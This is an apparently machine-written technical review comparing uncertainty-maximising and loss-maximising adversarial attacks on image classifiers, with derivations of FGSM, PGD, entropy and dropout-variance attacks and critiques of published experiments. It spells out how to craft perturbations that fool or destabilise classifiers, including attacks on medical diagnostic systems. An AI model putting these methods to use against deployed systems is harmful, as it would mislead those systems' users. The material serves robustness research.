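# Comparing uncertainty-maximising and loss-maximising adversarial attacks on neural classifiers

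## Adversarial perturbations, predictive uncertainty and the question

A neural classifier is a program that assigns an input, usually an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to the input to make the classifier choose the wrong class. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they shifted each pixel by about the smallest amount an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

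Most adversarial attacks are loss-maximising. They shift an image's pixels to increase the network's loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. An uncertainty-maximising attack shifts the pixels to increase some measure of how unsure the classifier is, regardless of the right answer. *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations* (Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues, 2022) calls these uncertainty-driven perturbations, and *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) calls them under-confidence attacks.

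Does making a classifier uncertain cause errors as often as increasing its loss does? Two sets of experiments from 2021 produced different results. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples*, found the two attacks about equally successful, while Manunza (2021), in *On the Impact of Adversarial Training on Uncertainty Estimation*, found the uncertainty attack much weaker on some models. These results may not conflict, because the experiments used different quantities. Tuna and colleagues increased the variance between several versions of a network and counted how many correct answers became errors. Manunza mostly increased entropy and reported the accuracy that remained. Comparing the results requires exact definitions of these quantities.

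### From pixels to probabilities

An image reaches the network as a list of numbers, one for each pixel, or three for each pixel if the image is in colour. The network combines these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, using weights that training has already settled, and produces one raw score for each class. The raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ for $C$ classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

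$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number (the temperature) changes the probabilities but not the prediction.

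The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy loss. If the correct class is $y$, it is

$$L = -\log p_y$$

with natural logarithms here and below. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. It falls to zero when the correct class has probability 1, and it has no upper limit. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss over many labelled examples. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input to increase the loss on one example.

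A higher loss does not always produce an error. If $p_y$ is above one half, no other class can be more probable, so the prediction is right. If $p_y$ is below $1/C$, some other class must be more probable, so the prediction is wrong. Any loss below 0.69 therefore guarantees a right prediction, and with ten classes, any loss above 2.30 guarantees a wrong one. Between these values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other nine classes.

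### What the attacker may change

Without a limit on the change, the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$. Most of the experiments discussed here apply it to each pixel separately, so every entry in the list of changes $\delta$ must lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. In mathematical notation this is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, and the set of allowed images is called an $L_\infty$ ball around the original. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each pixel by at most 8 levels on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The result must also be a valid image, so an attacker working with brightness between 0 and 1 sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

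Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the loss-maximising attacker's task in one line:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $x$ is the original image and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear score to explain why such tiny changes matter. The classifier multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each change increases the score, for a total rise of $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. If ε = 0.1 and $m$ = 0.05, the score rises by 3.9 on a 28-by-28 grey image, which has 784 pixels. With weights of the same size, it rises by about 750 on a 224-by-224 colour image, because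 there are far more pixel values, each still changed by only 0.1. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

### FGSM, BIM and PGD

In a deep network, the attacker can't read the right direction from the weights, so they use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. For each pixel, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.

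The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that the gradient indicates:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the slope for each pixel, not its size. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, this single step is the most damaging change the budget allows. In a deep network, the slopes change along the way, so the direction chosen at the start may be wrong by the end of the step.

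The basic iterative method (BIM) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. Starting from $x_0 = x$,

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here "clip" sets any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the nearest value within that budget. Tuna and colleagues took ten steps of 0.2ε on their images of digits and clothing, so without clipping a pixel could have changed by 2ε, twice the budget.

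Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a random point inside the budget instead of the original image:

$$x_0 = x + u, \quad u \text{ uniform on } [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^n, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which means moving to the nearest allowed point. For a limit on the largest pixel change, projection is the same operation as the clipping in BIM, although some descriptions present it as a difference. PGD differs from BIM in its random start, which also lets the attacker try again from somewhere else. Manunza writes PGD-50-10 for an attack with 50 steps and 10 random starts that keeps the result with the highest loss. The PGD formula printed in the paper by Mądry and colleagues has the gradient at $x$, but each step needs it at the current point $x_t$.

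PGD is a common yardstick for other attacks, and decent evidence supports this use. For each of a handful of test images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different images, but the final losses were all close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjecture that an attack that uses only gradients of the loss will not do much better. This evidence covers only the loss. An attacker can replace $L$ in the three updates with any quantity that has a usable gradient, but whether PGD would maximise that quantity as reliably is an open question.

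### Entropy

The most common quantity to put there is predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

The entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all classes are equally probable. This maximum is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. Manunza's printed definition omits the minus sign, though the algorithm includes it. An attacker who maximised the version without the minus sign would make the network more certain.

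Entropy is the average of the cross-entropy losses $-\log p_c$ that would result if each class $c$ were correct, weighted by the classifier's own probabilities. It therefore does not depend on the true label $y$. With the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 again, and the first class correct, the entropy is 0.83 and the loss is 0.41. Swapping the first and last probabilities leaves the entropy at 0.83 but raises the loss to 2.41 and makes the prediction wrong. The swap thus advances an attack that maximises loss but not one that maximises entropy.

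Experiments also show that classifiers can make errors at quite different levels of entropy. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares image classifiers trained in the ordinary way, on labelled examples, with classifiers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Under attack, the ordinary classifiers were more prone to overconfident errors, while the reinforcement-learning classifiers kept a higher entropy even when they were wrong.

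An attacker can also aim only to raise entropy, and such an attack can succeed without changing any predicted class. Some systems use entropy to detect inputs unlike anything in their training data. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), attacks that increased entropy on ordinary handwritten digits left a network nearly useless for that purpose.

### Disagreement between models

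A single set of class probabilities leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights. Many sets of weights usually fit the training data about equally well, and the resulting networks may give very different answers far from that data. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warn that people often misread softmax output as the model's confidence, when a model can be uncertain and still give one class a very high probability.

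Suppose one has $T$ such networks, and network $t$ gives class $c$ the probability $p_c^{(t)}$. Their mean prediction is

$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_c^{(t)}$$

and $H(\bar p)$ is its entropy. One way to measure how far the networks disagree is the variance of their probabilities, averaged over the classes, which is what Tuna and colleagues maximise:

$$V = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(p_c^{(t)}-\bar p_c\big)^2$$

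Another is mutual information, the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the separate predictions:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(p^{(t)}\big)$$

An example with two classes and two pairs of networks shows why entropy alone is not enough. In the first pair, both networks give class A a probability of 0.5. In the second, one network gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1.

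| | Both networks give 0.5 | One gives 0.9, the other 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction for class A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the mean prediction | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mean entropy of each network | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.37 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |

The mean prediction and its entropy are the same whether two networks both give 0.5 or one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. When both give 0.5, they agree that the input is ambiguous, as they might for a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because more training data would not reduce it. When they give 0.9 and 0.1, each prediction is fairly confident but the two conflict. More data could resolve the conflict, so this uncertainty is epistemic. An attack that maximises the entropy of the mean cannot increase it in either case, because it is already at its maximum of 0.69. An attack that maximises the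 variance could still push the predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 further apart, to 1 and 0.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, describe this split as the current standard, with the entropy of the mean as the total uncertainty, the mean entropy as the aleatoric part and the mutual information as the epistemic part. They also report criticism of the split, including that it lacks some expected theoretical properties. Other papers label entropy differently. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) lists it as aleatoric, while Manunza introduces it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In the table, the entropy of the mean is at its maximum both with and without disagreement, which supports calling it a total. It is safer to compare the formulas than the names when two papers both report an "uncertainty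 attack".

### Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles

The most direct way to get several plausible networks is to train several, which gives an ensemble, but this takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that needs only one trained network. Dropout was already a common training technique, which sets random units of the network to zero at each training step so that the network does not fit its examples too closely. Gal and Ghahramani also apply dropout at prediction time. They run the same image through the network $T$ times, with different units set to zero each time, and treat the results as the predictions of $T$ different models. The average is the prediction and the spread measures uncertainty. They justify this with a proof that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, a method that weighs every possible set of weights by how plausible it is given the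 data. The runs are only an approximate sample of those plausible networks.

The method suits an attacker because the variance over the runs has a gradient, so it can be used directly in FGSM or BIM. Each attack step then needs $T$ runs of the network. Tuna and colleagues used 50, while Manunza often used five and sometimes one. With one run, variance and mutual information are zero for every image, so the attack can only increase entropy.

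### Confidence and success

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Attacked images can destroy this agreement. When Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, one of the networks they tested misclassified 89.4% of the images, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

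Researchers commonly measure how well an attack works in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an attack turns 720 of those 900 into errors, the attack success rate is 720 out of 900, or 80%. The robust accuracy is 180 out of 1,000, or 18%. The two figures don't add up to 100% because robust accuracy is a share of all 1,000 images, including the 100 that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

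## Building an attack that maximises uncertainty

An uncertainty-maximising attack runs the same loop as BIM or PGD, with a measure of uncertainty $U$ in place of the loss:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x U(x_t)\big)\Big)$$

The loop runs until it meets a stopping rule. A single step of size ε gives the uncertainty version of FGSM. The published attacks differ mainly in their choice of $U$ and stopping rule.

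### Raising the entropy of one network

In the simplest version, $U$ is the predictive entropy $H(p)$ of a single network. Pagliardini and colleagues start the loop from the original image, without PGD's random start. They built the attack for adversarial training, in which a network is trained on perturbed images to make it harder to attack. For that purpose they draw the number of steps at random for each image, which an attacker who only wants errors has no reason to do. This places the perturbed images at various distances between the original and the decision boundary, where the two leading classes tie.

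The gradient reaches the pixels through the logits:

$$\nabla_x U = \sum_{k=1}^{C} \frac{\partial U}{\partial z_k}\,\nabla_x z_k$$

The term $\nabla_x z_k$ is how strongly each pixel affects the logit of class $k$. At a given image it is the same whatever the attacker maximises. The choice of measure only changes the weights $\partial U/\partial z_k$. For entropy they are

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

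This weight is positive when $-\log p_k$ is larger than $H$, so the step tends to raise the logits of less probable classes and lower those of more probable ones. For the cross-entropy loss, the weight is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class.

### Descending towards a uniform prediction

Ledda and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy too, but their under-confidence attack doesn't climb the entropy directly. It sets a target in which every class has probability $1/C$ and minimises the cross-entropy to that target:

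$$J = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log p_k$$

The step therefore has a minus sign, $x_t - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$. This formula is the one to implement, because the paper's general definition, printed just before it, swaps the maximum and the minimum, so the "under-confidence" attack would lower uncertainty. The experiments used PGD for 150 steps, after which the losses had converged. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

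Both objectives reach their optimum when the prediction is uniform, but optimising them takes different paths to that point. Descending $J$ gives logit $k$ a weight of $1/C - p_k$. For the earlier example, with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and the first class correct, the weights are as follows.

| Class probability | Raising the loss | Raising the entropy | Lowering $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
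| 0.665 (correct) | −0.335 | −0.283 | −0.332 |
| 0.245 | +0.245 | +0.141 | +0.089 |
| 0.090 | +0.090 | +0.142 | +0.243 |

All three attacks push the correct class down. The loss-maximising attack puts most of its upward push on the runner-up, the class most likely to overtake the correct one. Entropy ascent pushes the two wrong classes up about equally, and the uniform-target attack puts most of its upward push on the least probable class.

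The difference comes from the direction of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another that changes when the two swap places. If $u$ is the uniform distribution,

$$H(p) = \log C - \text{KL}(p\,\|\,u), \qquad J = \log C + \text{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$$

The same pair appears in training methods that discourage overconfidence. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) point out that label smoothing, which mixes a little of the uniform distribution into the training labels, uses $\text{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$. Reversing the direction gives their own penalty on low entropy. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2020) writes out both training losses and tests them as separate methods.

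The two objectives can rank images differently. Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and one image within the budget gives probabilities of 0.499, 0.500 and 0.001, while another gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropies are 0.70 and 0.64, so entropy ascent favours the first image, which the network misclassifies. The values of $J$ are 2.77 and 1.61, so descent on $J$ favours the second image, which the network classifies correctly with 80% confidence. A single near-zero probability makes $J$ large but hardly affects the entropy. With two classes, both objectives rank images the same way, and for a single network they give the same sign steps.

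The budget often keeps the attacker well short of a uniform prediction, so the two attacks can end at different images. The entropy Ledda and colleagues report after their attack is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could reach, and direct ascent on entropy might find a higher value. However, the gradient of their objective is less likely to round to zero when a network is almost certain, because the weight of the top class in $J$ is then close to $-(1 - 1/C)$, while all the entropy weights are close to zero.

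The uniform target also works on the average prediction of many sampled networks. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* gives two such attacks. One minimises the squared distance between the average prediction $\bar p$ and the uniform distribution $u$. The other minimises $\text{KL}(u\,\|\,\bar p)$, which is the objective of Ledda and colleagues with $\bar p$ in place of $p$. Both attacks step along an estimate of the gradient rather than its sign, and limit the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the original image rather than the change to each pixel.

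Estimating the gradient of $\log \bar p_k$ from samples introduces bias, because the gradient is a ratio of two averages, and a ratio of sample averages is biased even when each average is not. The researchers remove the bias by combining estimates from different sample sizes. The entropy of an average prediction contains the same logarithm, so an attack that estimates this entropy from five dropout runs has the same problem.

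### Raising the disagreement between dropout runs

Tuna and colleagues use the mean variance $V$ defined earlier and estimate it afresh at each step from $T = 50$ dropout runs. Backpropagation through all 50 runs gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_x V = \frac{2}{CT}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(p_c^{(t)} - \bar p_c\big)\,\nabla_x p_c^{(t)}$$

Each step is meant to raise a run's probability for a class if it is above the average across runs, and to lower it if it is below. This increases existing disagreements between runs. The formula doesn't use the correct class or the runner-up. If all 50 runs agree exactly, the gradient is zero and the attack can't start.

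The number of runs and the dropout rate both need care. A network in dropout mode normally drops a new random set of units on every call, so the attacker maximises a slightly different function at each step. Using more runs reduces this noise. The dropout rate largely determines how much the runs differ. For their clothing classifier, Tuna and colleagues list a rate of 0.5 in the description of the layers and 0.25 in the training settings, so anyone replicating the attack has to check which one their released code uses.

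### Stopping at the first error, or turning round

A loss-maximising attacker can safely use all the available steps, because a higher loss generally takes the image further from the correct class. The choice of how many steps to use matters more when the attacker maximises uncertainty. Tuna and colleagues test two rules, which they call A and B.

Under variant A, the attacker records the class the network predicts for the original image, checks the prediction after every step, and stops as soon as it changes. The result is the image at that step.

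Under variant B, the attacker carries on after the first change but reverses the sign of the step:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t - \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x V(x_t)\big)\Big)$$

From then on the attack lowers uncertainty. If this works, the image moves deeper into the wrong class and the network misclassifies it with high confidence. For example, the network classified a handwritten 6 as a 4 after the fourth step and still did so after the last step, with less variance than at the crossing.

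Reversing direction to reduce uncertainty can also undo the attack. Suppose images lie on a line, with the original at 0, the decision boundary at 0.5 and a step length of 0.2. After three steps the image is at 0.6, just inside the wrong class. If uncertainty peaks at 0.55, the image has already passed the peak, and a step downhill takes it to 0.8, deeper into the wrong class. If uncertainty peaks at 0.7, the image hasn't reached the peak, and a step downhill takes it to 0.4, back in the original class. Tuna and colleagues argue that the variance they use to measure uncertainty can peak beyond the boundary.

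In their printed algorithm, the switch to lowering uncertainty is permanent. If an image falls back into its original class, the algorithm does not push it out again, and the remaining steps usually make the network more confident in the original answer. If the two variants use the same random draws, B therefore cannot have a higher success rate than A, because any image that ends in a wrong class under B must have changed class at some step, and A would have stopped there. Tuna and colleagues found lower success rates for B on all three of their datasets. An attacker who wants confident errors could avoid these failures by saving the first misclassified image and returning to it if the later steps lead back to the original class.

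An attack with a fixed number of steps and no reversal needs a rule for which image to keep. The network may still classify the image with the highest uncertainty correctly, even if it misclassified an earlier image from the same attack. The attacker also has to choose what counts as the prediction. Near the decision boundary, the network with dropout off can give a different class from the average of 50 runs with dropout on, so the stopping check and the final count should use the same type of prediction.

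### Adding a loss step

The hybrid attack of Tuna and colleagues takes both steps at once and stops at the first change of class:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x V(x_t)\big) + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack combines the variance gradient, computed with dropout on, and the loss gradient, computed with dropout off. The argument for combining them is that a trained network only approximates the ideal classifier, so following the gradient of its loss can lead to a poor local maximum, and a slightly different direction may lead out of it.

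They support this with two images of digits. For a 7, the two gradients had the same sign on 693 of the 784 pixels. They plotted the loss around the image along three pairs of directions: the loss gradient and a random direction, the uncertainty gradient and the same random direction, and the two gradients together. The highest losses were 3.78, 3.71 and 4.17, respectively. For a second digit, the signs agreed on only 639 pixels, and the highest losses were 0.29, 0.81 and 0.85. The uncertainty gradient produced an error on this digit, but the loss gradient did not. So the uncertainty gradient can find errors that a fixed loss direction misses, though two images are too few to tell how often this happens. The plots also use fixed directions, whereas an iterative loss attack recomputes its direction at each step.

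The hybrid also differs from the pure attacks in step length. A pixel moves by 2α where the two signs agree and stays put where they disagree, because the two moves cancel. On the 7, 88% of the pixels move twice as far as in either pure attack and the other 12% don't move. On the handwritten 6, the pure attacks needed four steps to cause an error and the hybrid needed two, which Tuna and colleagues take as proof that the hybrid is more effective. But with their usual digit setting of α = 0.2ε, two hybrid steps can move a pixel as far as four pure steps, 0.8ε. The comparison needs a loss attack with a step of 2α as a control, because that attack might have been just as quick.

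Alternating the steps avoids the cancellation. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* describes an earlier attack of this kind, PGD+, which alternates between PGD steps against the average prediction and against the uncertainty.

### Using uncertainty to choose where to perturb

Uncertainty can also decide which pixels to change, while the loss decides how to change them. Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues (2021), in *Localized Uncertainty Attacks*, train a second network, the mask model, that looks at an image and gives each pixel value a probability of being selected. Sampling from these probabilities produces a mask ω of ones and zeros, and the attacker may only change the values marked with a one. The mask model learns to increase

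$$U(\omega \odot x) + \max_{\delta} L_{\text{adv}}(x + \omega \odot \delta,\, y) - \lambda\,\|\omega\|_1$$

where ⊙ multiplies the image and the mask value by value. The first term is the mutual information when the classifier sees only the selected parts of the original image, with everything else set to zero. The second is the loss an attacker can reach by changing only those parts. The third is a penalty on the number of selected values, since a mask that covered everything would give back an ordinary attack.

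Computing mutual information requires several models, but most classifiers are a single fixed network. For these classifiers, Dia and colleagues train a small surrogate that takes the output $h$ of the second-to-last layer and predicts a spread σ. They draw random vectors around $h$ with that spread, turn each into class probabilities and compute the mutual information from the results. The perturbation comes from a 100-step PGD attack on a loss, so by the definitions used here this is a loss-maximising attack that uses uncertainty to choose pixels.

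The masks made the changes sparser. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.2% accuracy, an ordinary attack with a budget of 8/255 changed 87% of the pixel values and the masked attack changed 55%. Both reduced accuracy to zero. On an adversarially trained classifier, accuracy fell to 30.6% under the ordinary attack, 33.3% under the masked attack and 61.5% when a random mask replaced the learned one.

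Comparison with a random mask shows that the choice of pixels matters, but it doesn't show that uncertainty makes the choice effective. The mask model's objective also contains the adversarial loss, which by itself would train the model to select pixels that cause errors. Training a mask model without the uncertainty term would separate the two effects.

### Cost per step

A gradient step on one network takes a forward pass, which computes the prediction, and a backward pass. The variance attack needs both passes for every dropout run.

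| What the attacker follows | Forward passes per step | Backward passes per step |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy of one network | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy to the uniform target | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of $T$ dropout runs | $T$ | $T$ |
| Hybrid of variance and loss | $T + 1$ | $T + 1$ |

Checking for a change of class adds at most one forward pass per step. With $T = 50$, a ten-step variance attack uses 500 forward and 500 backward passes, the same as PGD-50-10 on the loss, which takes 50 steps from each of 10 random starts. A variance attack can therefore need fifty times as much computation as a loss attack with the same number of steps.

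Some of this computation is avoidable. Dropout runs differ only from the first dropout layer onwards, and in the digit classifier of Tuna and colleagues that layer comes after the third convolution. An attacker could compute the earlier layers once per step, share the result among all 50 runs, and merge the backward passes at the same point. The masked attack of Dia and colleagues requires running attacks on many images beforehand to train the mask model, but each later attack needs only one extra pass to produce the mask.

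### What the attack gains from not needing a label

None of the pure uncertainty measures contains the correct class $y$. Pagliardini and colleagues list this as an advantage because it lets them perturb unlabelled images. Ledda and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tampers with patients' records to make a diagnostic system unsure about all of them, which overloads a hospital with unnecessary tests. The attacker would not need to know any of the diagnoses. The hybrid attack lacks this advantage because its loss step uses $y$.

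The advantage of not needing labels is small when the goal is to cause errors. A loss-maximising attacker without labels can increase the loss on the class that the network predicts for the original image. If that prediction is correct, the gradient and every later step are the same as for an attacker who knows the label. Tuna and colleagues attack only images that their networks originally classified correctly, so in their experiments a loss-maximising attack would have had the same success rate with or without labels.

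*Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) also avoids the need for true labels, by assigning test inputs an arbitrary class to compute loss gradients. TRADES, an adversarial training method that Pagliardini and colleagues use for comparison, searches for the perturbed image whose prediction differs most from the prediction for the original. This needs no label either, but the search has to start from a nearby point because the difference has zero gradient at the original image.

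Labels matter for images that the network already misclassifies. An attacker who knows the correct class can keep lowering its probability. One who increases the loss on the predicted class lowers the probability of a wrong class, and may make the network predict the correct one. Raising uncertainty carries the same risk, because it also lowers the probability of the predicted class.

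## When raising uncertainty changes the predicted class

With two classes and a single network, raising the entropy and raising the loss move the image in the same direction until it crosses the decision boundary, and in opposite directions after that. With more classes, the two directions can differ while the prediction is still correct. With several networks, the point where they disagree most may not be on the boundary.

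### Two classes and one network

Let $z$ be the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit. The correct class then has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the prediction is correct when $z$ is positive. The slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so the slope of the loss $-\log p$ is

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = -\frac{1}{p}\,p(1-p) = -(1-p)$$

With two classes, the entropy is $-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$. Its slope in $p$ is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which equals $-z$, so

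$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

The pixels affect both quantities only through $z$. Multiplying each slope by $\nabla_x z$ gives the two gradients the attackers follow, and one is a multiple of the other:

$$\nabla_x H = z\,p\;\nabla_x L$$

While the prediction is correct, $zp$ is positive, so the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel. FGSM and BIM use only the signs, so two attacks that start from the same image with the same step length and budget produce the same sequence of images until the prediction changes. They therefore change the prediction on the same images and at the same step. FGSM takes only one step, so its two versions give identical results on every image that the network originally classified correctly.

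Once $z$ is negative, so is $zp$, and the two attacks move every pixel in opposite directions. Suppose the classifier is linear, $z$ starts at 1.0, each step changes it by 0.3, and the budget is large enough for all the steps.

| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ when raising the loss | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| $z$ when raising the entropy | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

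Both attacks cause an error at step 4. The entropy attack then moves back and forth across the decision boundary, so an attacker who keeps the last image ends with a misclassified image after ten steps but not after nine. An attacker who keeps the image with the highest entropy never ends with a misclassified one, because the correctly classified image at $z = 0.1$ is closer to the boundary than the misclassified image at $z = -0.2$.

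The equality also depends on using only the sign of the gradient. At $z = 0.1$ the slope of the loss is −0.475, while the slope of the entropy is only −0.025. An attacker who raises entropy by stepping along the gradient itself therefore slows down near the boundary and, with small enough steps, never crosses it.

Manunza shows this geometry in a two-dimensional example with two classes, using a classifier with dropout and one hidden layer of 50 units. After 15 steps, the PGD points had crossed the boundary, while the entropy points had gathered next to it. Manunza concludes that entropy ascent does not cross the boundary even with an unlimited budget. This is right for two classes and one fixed network if the steps are tiny, but an ordinary step can move the image across the boundary, as the table shows.

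Manunza also ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs for 1,000 steps with no limit on the size of the perturbation. A person could still recognise the objects after the entropy attack, but could hardly recognise them after PGD. This suggests that entropy ascent stops much earlier, though the network may still misclassify an image that a person recognises.

Stopping near the boundary is an advantage in adversarial training. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that if the budget is more than half the distance between two classes, a loss-maximising attack can move a training image into the other class's region while it keeps its old label. Training on such images teaches the classifier the wrong label.

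### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, raising one logit lowers every other class's probability. The softmax derivative is $\partial p_c/\partial z_j = p_c(1 - p_j)$ when $c = j$ and $-p_c\,p_j$ otherwise. Substituting this into the derivative of the entropy gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = -\sum_{c}(\log p_c + 1)\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_j} = -p_j(\log p_j + 1) + p_j\sum_c p_c(\log p_c + 1)$$

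The last sum equals $1 - H$, which leaves the weight given earlier:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = -p_j(\log p_j + H)$$

*STARE* (2026), a paper on training language models, writes the same gradient as $p_j(s_j - H)$, where $s_j = -\log p_j$ is the surprisal of outcome $j$ and the entropy $H$ is the average surprisal. Entropy ascent therefore raises the logits of outcomes with probability below $e^{-H}$ and lowers the logits of those with probability above it.

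The runner-up's probability can be above the threshold e^(−H), where H is the entropy in nats. A gradient step on the logits that raises entropy then lowers the runner-up's logit. Suppose five classes have probabilities 0.45, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and the first is correct. The entropy is 1.18 nats, so the threshold is 0.31, and the runner-up's 0.40 is above it.

| Class | Probability | Slope of the loss | Slope of the entropy |
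|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.45 | −0.55 | −0.17 |
| Runner-up | 0.40 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Each of the other three | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 |

Both attacks lower the correct class's logit. The loss attack also raises the runner-up's logit, while the entropy attack lowers it and raises the logits of three classes that are unlikely to be predicted. If the attacker could change the logits directly, a loss step would close the gap between the top two classes about five times as fast as an entropy step of the same length.

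This reversal happens only when two classes are well ahead of the others. If the three smallest probabilities each stay at 0.05, entropy ascent raises the runner-up's probability until it reaches about 0.32, with the correct class at 0.53, and lowers it above that point.

The result of each attack depends on which logits the image's pixels can change. Suppose the attacker controls one pixel, which affects only the runner-up's logit, and raising that logit by 0.12 is enough to cause a misclassification. The loss attack brightens the pixel and causes the misclassification, but the entropy attack darkens it, which lowers the logit and moves the image further from being misclassified.

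If the pixel affects only the correct class's logit, both attacks lower that logit, and the two leading classes tie at 0.42 each. Entropy is still rising at the tie, because 0.42 is above the dividing line, and it peaks only when the correct class falls to 0.29 and the runner-up rises to 0.51. Entropy ascent therefore crosses the boundary and stays on the other side, however small its steps. Manunza's claim that entropy ascent stops at the boundary does not extend to more than two classes.

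If an attacker could change each logit independently, raising entropy in tiny steps would never change the logits' order. Entropy has the same slope with respect to any two equal logits, so a lower logit can reach a higher one only in the limit. Changes in the predicted class come from steps that overshoot or from pixels that move several logits together. Real pixels routinely affect several logits, so the formula for the logits alone can't predict how often the attack succeeds on a given network.

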